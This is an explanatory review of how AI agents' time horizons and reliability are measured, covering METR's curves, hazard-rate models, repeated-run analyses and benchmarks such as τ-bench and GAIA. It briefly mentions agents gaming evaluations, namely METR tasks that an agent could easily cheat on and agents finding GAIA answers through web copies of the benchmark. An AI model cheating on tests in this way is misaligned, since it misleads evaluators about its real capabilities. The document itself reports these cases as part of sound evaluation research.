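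Moss therefore distinguishes two 80% horizons. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, while the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random. For example, an agent might succeed 80% of the time on 20-minute tasks of average difficulty, 95% of the time on easy ones and 30% of the time on hard ones. If all three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random 20-minute task is 68%, so its typical 80% horizon is 20 minutes but its marginal one is shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, where higher success on easy tasks offsets lower success on hard ones.

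The marginal horizon is the one to use for planning, because someone who gives an agent a new task doesn't know whether it is harder than average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. GPT-5.2, the best model in the analysis, had a marginal horizon of roughly six minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by about an order of magnitude.

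Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks, because METR fits it to every run of every task at each length. It should therefore come close to the marginal horizon, even without a separate term for difficulty. In the discussion under the post, Moss accepted that METR had not computed the typical horizon but doubted that its figure was marginal either. Barry, whose separate statistical model used the marginal definition, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Moss treated all the human times as exact. Errors in the experts' estimates would then look like differences in difficulty, and Moss had expected that modelling those errors would shrink the gap between the two horizons.

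The later analysis by Nguyen and Fithian also weighs against a tenfold correction. It averages over tasks of different difficulty, as Moss recommends, but lets the spread in difficulty vary with task length and accounts for task families. For the strongest models, its success curves nearly match those from a plain logistic fit with a shared slope. Moss was right that an 80% horizon has to allow for unusually hard tasks, but METR's figures already seem to do so, at least approximately.

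Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the logistic curve, which assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced this straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and used the same spline for all 26 models in their data. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

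To test the spline, they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. On average, the spline did better than the logistic curve on all twelve of their measures, which covered both 50% and 80% success. Most of the gain came from models with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

This flat stretch matters more for 80% horizons, because the 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all fall within it. If an agent succeeded on 81% of two-minute tasks and 79% of 30-minute tasks, its 80% horizon could lie anywhere between two and 30 minutes. A gain of one or two percentage points could then lengthen the horizon many times over without making much difference to a user.

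The finding barely weakens the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use units of time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). METR's horizons therefore rank the models well and show how far apart they are in ability, even where the horizons are inaccurate in minutes. It is unknown whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours or whether the curve flattens or steepens there too.

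### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of t99 = h × 99^(−1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is 29 seconds for GPT-5. For Opus 4.6, it is 19 seconds with the model's own slope and about two minutes with Barry's shared slope. The curve is probably unreliable this far from its 50% point, since the 19-second figure would make Opus 4.6 less dependable than GPT-5 on very short tasks even though its 50% horizon is five times as long.

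Different curves can also agree at 50% and 80% success but differ at higher success rates. If a logistic curve has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as the p^n model, its 50% horizon is 43 times its 99% horizon, compared with 69 times in the p^n model. Data on 50% and 80% success can't determine which is more accurate.

Kwa estimates that for a direct measurement, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of them, and one with a rate of 98% about six. The tasks would have to be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind that the agent fails at in practice. They would also have to be very short, which according to METR makes them harder to design and to time people on.

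To measure a 99% time horizon, far fewer than 1% of the tasks can have faults such as unclear instructions or a wrong answer key. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. METR's existing suite falls well short of this standard. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR changed or removed 68 of the original 170 tasks, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat.

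Some agents might have no 99% horizon. One of Barry's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, however short the task. Barry chose the cap partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. An agent that fails slightly more than one in 100 trivial tasks has no 99% horizon, even if it can complete half of all week-long projects.

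### Why the doubling time is more certain than the horizons

If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would stay the same, because the ratios between horizons would not change. Only errors that grow or shrink with task length affect it. On the January 2026 task suite, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. If the figure for Opus 4.6 alone were double the true value, there would be 6.7 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, which is about 15% longer.

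A more thorough check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful attempts imply, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

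ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth of the horizon look too slow. The long tasks without human timings present a similar risk, since experts could consistently overestimate or underestimate their length. Kwa thinks this would matter little for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that it could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

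The published doubling times describe the 50% horizon. They also apply to the 80% horizon if the slope is the same for all models, but not if the ratios in the table reflect a real change. Even the 50% horizon may not keep doubling at a steady rate. Assuming exponential growth, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), but a curve with accelerating growth and one that eventually levels off fitted the same data equally well. The average forecast for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with exponential growth and November 2027 with accelerating growth. On the curve that levels off, models almost never reached it.

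## Whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but does not explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would take to do it.

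If Ord is right, the 50% horizon alone gives an agent's success rate on tasks of any length. Other researchers soon proposed different curves. The debate then shifted from which curve fits best to whether any such curve can show what happens during a task.

### Ord's half-life

A constant hazard rate is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with half-life h completes a task of length t with probability

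S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. Suppose it is one working day. The agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, although Tuesday's work is no harder. Ord uses this example to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. How a task breaks down into parts makes no difference in this model: a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

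The horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the 50% horizon, so the ratios are the same as in the p^n model. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. The 99.9% horizon is about a tenth of the 99% horizon.

Ord also converted these ratios into delays. If all horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time was 4.5 months, and at that pace the delay for 99% would be a little over two years.

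The evidence for a constant failure rate was only suggestive. Ord drew exponential curves through METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it needs one number per agent instead of two, but didn't run a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, while a constant rate predicts about a third, but the difference was within the noise. Ord inferred from the fit that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

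The people METR timed didn't follow the constant-hazard pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that were around 1.5 hours long and more than 20% of those around 12 hours long. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for six hours, or four half-lives, so people departed from the model even further than he thought. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or that the curve may fall slowly because it pools people of different ability.

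The web version of Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) states that dividing the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task lengthens all horizons by that factor, whether or not the hazard rate is constant. All horizons can lengthen equally only if the hazard rate drops by the same factor throughout the task. METR originally estimated doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 for the 80% horizon, which suggested a uniform drop. The ratio between the two horizons has grown since then. Unless that growth comes from the curve fitting, agents have improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

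### Hamilton's Weibull curve

In the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents* (2026), Fergus Hamilton tested Ord's idea by fitting a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. Peto's paradox, a puzzle in biology, is that a blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger models suppress errors in a similar way.

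The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes and breakdowns, is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape κ determines how the hazard rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate rises if κ is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as for newborns, who face the most danger early in life. With κ at 0.7, the hazard rate drops by about 19% each time the distance into the task doubles.

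Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More powerful models had a much lower hazard rate overall, but κ did not correlate with model size. Hamilton interpreted these results to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while a model keeps making errors at a higher background rate.

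In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. A declining rate means that the half-life model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

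For the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. If a person has a κ of 0.37, an agent has a κ of 0.6, and both have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, then on 12-hour tasks the person succeeds 22% of the time, close to what METR observed, and the agent 9%. On one-minute tasks, the person succeeds 88% of the time and the agent 95%.

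Ord remained puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an exceptional 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like κ would have explained this, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models. Ord tentatively suggested that the data for any individual model are scarce and noisy.

The Weibull curve also fits no better than METR's logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. Barry tested alternative curves for METR on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull did about as well as a logistic with a separate slope for each model. After Barry corrected for errors in the human times, the two curves gave 80% horizons of 74 and 76 minutes for Opus 4.6.

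### Task length as a difficulty rating

Jacob Hilton gives another explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He starts from the observation that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard part, and simplifies by ignoring everything except the hardest part, instead of treating risk as building up minute by minute.

In Hilton's toy version, each task has a set of random numbers representing the difficulties of its parts, and the agent has its own set. The agent completes the task if its highest number is higher than the task's highest. If the agent has 30 numbers and the task has 10, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent succeeds 30 times out of 40. Bradley–Terry scores work the same way in games such as chess, where a player with three times the opponent's score wins three games in four.

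If a task's score is proportional to its length, the success rate is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's logistic curve with the slope β fixed at 1. An agent then succeeds on a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with a quarter under a constant hazard rate. Like Ord's model, this one needs only a single number per agent, and it explains why METR's curve has a logistic shape.

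Hilton checked the prediction against the slopes in METR's original data. The slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 1.01. Most were slightly below 1, which would be expected if errors in the human times flattened the curve. The slope of 0.56 for people and the later slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 are harder to reconcile with the constant-risk model, unless such errors had a larger effect in those cases.

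Hilton points out that Ord's model doesn't account for an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for failures on parts easier than the hardest one. A better model would give longer tasks both more parts and harder parts, but it would need more parameters than the data could support. Ord replied that it would be more natural to require the agent to pass every part in turn, with a different chance of success at each. Ord also described the constant hazard rate as a null hypothesis that better models would eventually outperform.

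### One agent under three curves

These curves predict similar success rates for tasks near the 50% horizon but very different ones for tasks much shorter or longer. The table shows each curve's predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's headline estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 232 min | 10 min | 62 s | 6% |
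| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 143 min | 1.7 min | 4 s | 16% |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 127 min | 2.3 min | 8 s | 25% |

At 80% success, the longest horizon is less than twice the shortest. At 99% it is six times as long, and at 99.9% about sixteen times. The curves differ most at the success rates someone would want before letting an agent work unsupervised. A manager who believed the constant-hazard figure might hand over ten-minute jobs and expect one in 100 to fail, but under the Weibull curve about one in 28 would.

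The gap between the Weibull and logistic figures depends on the slopes chosen. A logistic curve as steep as the Weibull at the 50% point, with a β of 0.97, has a 99% horizon of 6.3 minutes, nearly four times the Weibull's. Ord gives a much larger gap, with the logistic 99% horizon 20 times the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

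Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 largely independent tasks. Even then, a large set of easy tasks might provide little evidence about long ones, because the two differ in kind as well as in length.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Hamilton acknowledges that human time and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data. This is a problem for the claim that hazard rates fall, because each point on the curve comes from a different set of tasks. Ord explained in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the hazard rate averaged over all tasks will appear to fall even if it is constant within each one. The 2026 post that accepts Hamilton's result doesn't return to this warning.

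Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last column shows the success rates predicted from the success rate on one-hour tasks if all tasks had the same constant hazard rate.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 71% |
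| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

The hazard rate is constant within each group, but pooling the success rates for all tasks and treating them as the result of a single process makes the chance of failure appear to fall from 29% in the first hour to 9% in the eighth. This happens because hard tasks make up half of the seven-hour tasks but only about 1% of those the agent completes, so almost all of the remaining successes come from easy tasks.

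The mix also looks realistic by METR's measures. Its 50% horizon is 144 minutes and its 80% horizon is 37 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which matches METR's original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An eightfold difference between easy and hard tasks is not extreme either. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as a task one standard deviation easier than average that is about 22 times as long.

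Hilton's model can also be read as having a constant hazard rate within a run, because once the agent has drawn its highest number, every further part of the task has the same chance of exceeding it. The curve is logistic only because it averages over runs with lucky and unlucky draws.

The low κ for people may have a similar cause. METR's human curve combines people of different skill as well as tasks of different difficulty, while each agent's curve describes a single agent. Combining people of different skill would lower κ even if people were no better than agents at correcting their mistakes.

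### What pairs of runs can reveal

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao turned the mixing argument into a theorem. The model assumes that the hazard rate follows the same pattern in every task but is higher throughout in some tasks than in others. Zhao proved that a given κ, the Weibull shape of the curve over all tasks, is compatible with any shape k within a single task as long as k ≥ κ. A κ of 0.6 therefore rules out a hazard rate that falls very steeply within tasks, but not one that falls gently, stays constant or rises. The same is true of METR's logistic curve, with β in place of κ.

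In one of Zhao's simulations, each task had a constant hazard rate, and only the level of that rate differed between tasks. The Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the values that had persuaded Ord, and so wrongly implied that the hazard rate fell during each task. No amount of extra data on single runs would correct this error, because constant rates that differ between tasks can produce the same curve as a rate that falls within each task.

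Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the two-group example, the chance of completing a two-hour task twice is 71% for an easy task (84% of 84%) and 6% for a hard one. The average is 38%, the same as the success rate for a single run of a four-hour task, because two runs of a two-hour task carry the same risk as one run of a four-hour task when the hazard rate is constant. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks.

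If the hazard rate rises during a task, the last two hours of a four-hour task are riskier than the first two. Completing a two-hour task twice avoids those later hours, so it is easier than completing a four-hour task once. It might be only as hard as completing a three-hour task once. If the hazard rate falls, starting again after two hours is riskier than continuing, so completing a two-hour task twice is as hard as completing a single task longer than four hours.

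An evaluator can therefore plot two curves against task length, one for success in a single run and one for success in both of two runs. On METR's logarithmic axis, where one unit is a doubling of length, the second curve is the first shifted by 1/k towards shorter tasks. A shift of 1 means the hazard rate is constant during the task, a smaller shift means it rises, and a larger shift means it falls.

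Three hypothetical agents illustrate how much the second curve adds. All have the same logistic curve, with a β of 0.8, but their within-task shapes are 0.8, 1 and 2, which give falling, constant and rising hazard rates. Each completes half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. By Zhao's formula, the chance of completing such a task twice in a row is 33% with a shape of 0.8, 36% with a shape of 1 and 43% with a shape of 2.

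This test also works without assuming the Weibull form. If the average hazard rate up to each point in a task never increases, the distance between the curves must be at least 1 at every task length. A distance reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against both a constant and a steadily falling rate, but it doesn't prove that the rate rises throughout the task.

### The results for METR's two releases

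Zhao applied the method to the results of individual runs that METR published with its original suite and with Time Horizon 1.1. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent replication. Zhao counted a model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes, which gave five frontier models in the first release and ten in the second.

Two runs of a task may agree for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, such as a server fault that could make all runs launched together fail. Such agreement brings the two curves closer and makes a rising hazard rate seem more likely than it is. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with at least an hour between batches.

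The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely below 1. Such an interval is evidence of a rising hazard rate.

| Data used | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

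For GPT-5 on the original suite, the estimate from different batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that value, GPT-5 is about as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a 74-minute task once. If the hazard rate were constant, the equivalent single task would take two hours.

Zhao found no sign of the falling hazard rate that Hamilton and Ord had inferred. In more than 600 estimates across different models and choices of data, no interval lay entirely above 1. Many of these estimates reuse the same runs. Zhao treats the result as a failure to detect a falling rate, not as evidence that none exists.

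The case for a rising hazard rate is weaker in the newer release. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people on, no frontier model's interval was entirely below 1. Across all 20 models in that release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 for the full set of tasks and 0.78 for those with measured times. For tasks with estimated times, it was 0.98 across the 13 models with enough data. Zhao suggests that the two groups may contain different kinds of tasks or that errors in the human times distort the results, but could not confirm either explanation. Ordinary random errors in human times should increase the distance between the curves and hide a rising hazard rate, so they can't explain a false finding of one.

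Several assumptions behind these results could be wrong. One is that runs from different batches share no cause of failure unrelated to the task. To move a frontier model's estimate to a constant hazard rate, the leftover correlation between runs would have to be between 0.26 and 0.65 in the newer release and between 0.57 and 0.77 in the older one. Those values are large, but Zhao's test for shared causes is weak. In simulations, it detected a correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

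The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that success over all tasks follows a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian make neither assumption, and their flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve did. When Zhao also tried a flexible curve, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be useful.

The most serious limit is that METR never tested the same task at several lengths. Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task therefore requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a four-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. For example, a four-hour programming task might require a design that the agent could never have found, so the run would have been certain to fail from the start.

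Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points, running each version repeatedly, and sometimes inserting errors on purpose. Comparing the versions would show whether the risk of failure rises as the task goes on, and the inserted errors would show whether agents recover from mistakes or make more after them. Some laboratory tasks already allow the comparison of versions, and in several of them error rates rise later in the task.

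### Which forecasts depend on the curve

A constant hazard rate within each task and a falling curve over all tasks can both be correct, as the two-group example shows. Pranay Mahendrakar makes a broader version of this point in *Three hazards under one horizon*, a preprint from October 2026. In Zhao's summary, Mahendrakar argues that constant hazard rates, steps that become less reliable, and logistic curves describe different levels of the same data. According to the preprint's full title, the choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability.

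The 12-hour agent shows how large the effect can be. If horizons double every 4.5 months and the shape of the curve stays fixed, the agent's successors reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours after about eight months under all three curves. METR reported a similar result nine months after the release of Opus 4.6, with horizons of about a working week, although on a new set of tasks.

Models reach a 99% horizon of eight hours after 25 months with a constant hazard rate, 35 months with the logistic curve and 37 months with the Weibull curve, even though all three projections start from the same measurement and grow at the same speed. The dates could differ much more if κ or β also changed from one generation of models to the next.

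Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and report how success rates are distributed across tasks, which would distinguish consistent agents from erratic ones with the same average score.

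## What repeated runs of the same task show

A single failed run doesn't show whether the task was beyond the agent or the agent made an error it usually avoids. Repeating the task helps to distinguish the two. Ten failures in ten runs suggest that the task is beyond the agent, while five failures in ten mean that it can do the task, but not reliably.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

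Suppose p is an agent's success rate on one task and S is the average of p over all tasks. The outcome of one run of a randomly chosen task has variance S(1 − S). Part of this comes from differences in p between tasks. The rest comes from chance within each task and equals the average of p(1 − p). Since pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, is the average of p², the two parts are

between tasks: pass^2 − S²

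within tasks: S − pass^2

Two runs of every task are therefore enough to estimate how much of the variance lies between tasks and how much within them, as long as there are many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each mixed task, S is 50% and pass^2 is 42%. Two thirds of the variance then lies between tasks and one third within them.

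An agent that has always or never succeeded at a task in repeated runs may not continue to do so. If its true success rate is 90%, it has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six of six runs, and if the rate is 5%, it has a 74% chance of failing all six. A task with a wrong answer key can also seem to be beyond agents' capabilities, because every agent will fail it.

### How often METR's runs agree

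Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of a model's runs of the same METR task had the same outcome. The outcomes matched in 83% of the sets of runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and a model had the same chance of success on all tasks that take humans the same time. The expected figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. Six independent runs all have the same outcome 94% of the time at a success rate of 99%, but only 3% of the time at 50%.

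Only 17% of the sets were mixed, instead of about 40%. Most of the difference probably arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are easy for a model and half are nearly impossible, its runs will mostly agree, even though its average success rate on one-hour tasks is about 50%. A task's difficulty also depends partly on the particular model, since a model may happen to know a software library that a stronger model doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian account for this by allowing runs of the same task by the same model to be correlated, so their fit gives less weight to extra runs, which mostly repeat the earlier results.

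There is no sign that shared faults, such as server failures, explain the agreement. In METR's newer release, Zhao estimated the extra correlation among runs launched together at −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. However, the test would often miss a small effect.

### Four successes in four runs

In the preprint *The reliability gap* (October 2026), Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría used the same METR data to estimate a stricter time horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs. According to Zhao, this horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on Time Horizon 1.1.

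If an agent always or never solved each task, succeeding in all four runs would be no harder than succeeding in one, and the two horizons would be equal. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, four runs of a one-hour task would carry the same risk as one run of a four-hour task, so the four-run horizon would be four times shorter. If METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 gave the success rate of every individual task, the agent would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes, and the four-run horizon would be eight times shorter.

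The table compares these cases. In the mixed case, taken from the earlier example, half the tasks have a half-life of eight hours and the other half have one of one hour. The last column gives the chance of four successes on tasks at the ordinary 50% horizon. For the observed case, it assumes both curves are logistic with a slope of 0.8.

| Case | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Four successes in four runs |
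|---|---|---|
| Each task always or never solved | 1 | 50% |
| Observed average | 2.3 to 2.4 | about 33% |
| Constant hazard, easy and hard tasks mixed | 4 | 22% |
| One constant hazard for all tasks | 4 | 6% |
| Logistic curve, equal difficulty at each length | 8 | 6% |

Repeated runs show both that agents are unreliable and that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Merlet Echavarría interprets the shorter horizon as a reliability gap, which is partly right because the horizon could not shrink unless agents sometimes failed tasks they can do. But the gap is much smaller than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. On tasks at the 50% horizon, agents succeed four times in a row about a third of the time, compared with the 6% expected if every run had an independent 50% chance of success.

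The factor is a poor measure of heterogeneity because it is four for any mix of constant hazard rates. It can fall to 2.3 only if each task's chance of failure rises faster than in proportion to its length. In Zhao's model, a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 corresponds to a within-task shape k of about 1.6. Like Zhao's own estimates, this value may reflect long tasks being harder rather than a hazard rate that rises during a task.

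An agent with an ordinary horizon of 12 hours would have a four-run horizon of about five hours, meaning it would succeed in all four runs 50% of the time on tasks of that length. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 gives a single-run success rate of 66% on five-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, the agent would succeed four times in a row only 19% of the time. A manager who could find out which five-hour tasks the agent does dependably could therefore delegate many of them, even though its average success rate on such tasks is poor.

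### Reliability and accuracy across fifteen models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Rabanser and colleagues first released in February 2026, divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines the frequency and severity of violations such as incorrect refunds. The overall score averages the first three dimensions, and safety is kept separate because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

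The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks involve browsing the web and handling files. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each and injected faults with a probability of 20%. Where a model allowed it, they turned off random sampling, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

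Overall, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. The blog post *New Paper* had already reported a modest gain in reliability over the 18 months that the preprint covered.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales are hard to compare because reliability starts much closer to its maximum of 1. Accuracy and reliability also rise together, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents.

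Part of this correlation comes from how reliability is scored. Predictability uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. An agent that always claims to be certain of success gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more reliable just by solving more tasks. Between the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, consistency from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. About three quarters of the gain therefore comes from predictability.

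Recent agents look better when measured by the consistency of their outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues describe consistency as low across all models, but the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 and the other eleven between 0.55 and 0.80. Pooling the two benchmarks and correcting for the small number of runs makes it possible to estimate from these scores how much of the variance in outcomes is within tasks rather than between them. The share within tasks is roughly 24% to 36% for the four most accurate agents and 34% to 56% for the others. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the most accurate agents' failures depend more on the task and less on chance than those of the other agents.

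The preprint could not show this pattern properly because an error in its formula gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36. Princeton also reports that agents could find GAIA's answers in three ways, including through copies of the benchmark on the web, which the researchers blocked for the final version.

### Longer tasks

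GAIA and τ-bench don't vary task length systematically. Khanal and colleagues do in *Beyond pass@1*, with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each field has 33 tasks at each of four lengths, from under five minutes to over two hours of human time. Ten open-weight models attempted every task three times with each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

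The effect of task length depended heavily on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks, and the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a human is therefore a much better guide to difficulty in software engineering than in document processing. The ranking of models also changed as tasks got longer, so short tests can mislead someone choosing a model for long jobs. A harness that stored notes from earlier in the run didn't improve any model's partial-credit score on long tasks, and it lowered some.

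The study also compares how much success rates vary on long and short tasks. For the strongest models, the variance was at least 2.37 times as large on long tasks as on short ones, while for weaker models the ratio was at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues call the larger increase a sign of capability. It arises because variance is greatest when about half of the results are successes. A strong model that goes from 95% success on short tasks to 50% on long ones moves towards that point, but a weak model that goes from 50% to 10% moves away from it. The variance is also measured across tasks, so a high value can come largely from differences in difficulty and doesn't mean that repeated runs of the same task disagree.

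Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorganised. They detected these by a jump in the entropy of the last five tool calls, which is high when an agent switches between many tools. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to those models' more ambitious plans, which have more steps. Five calls is a short window, though, so an agent that needs several tools in quick succession could look disorganised without being confused.

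### From the first τ-bench to current agents

The 2024 results of τ-bench first drew attention to the gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding repeatedly. Khanal and colleagues quote its figures for GPT-4o on simulated shop conversations, where the model succeeded 61% of the time in a single run but completed only 25% of tasks in all eight runs. The tasks clearly differed in difficulty, because if each had had a 61% success rate, the model would have completed only 1.9% of them in all eight runs.

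Later work found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all agents but didn't reliably raise consistency. With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score. *J-tau* (2026) presents a Japanese version of the benchmark that also repairs invalid tasks, and it tests models including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

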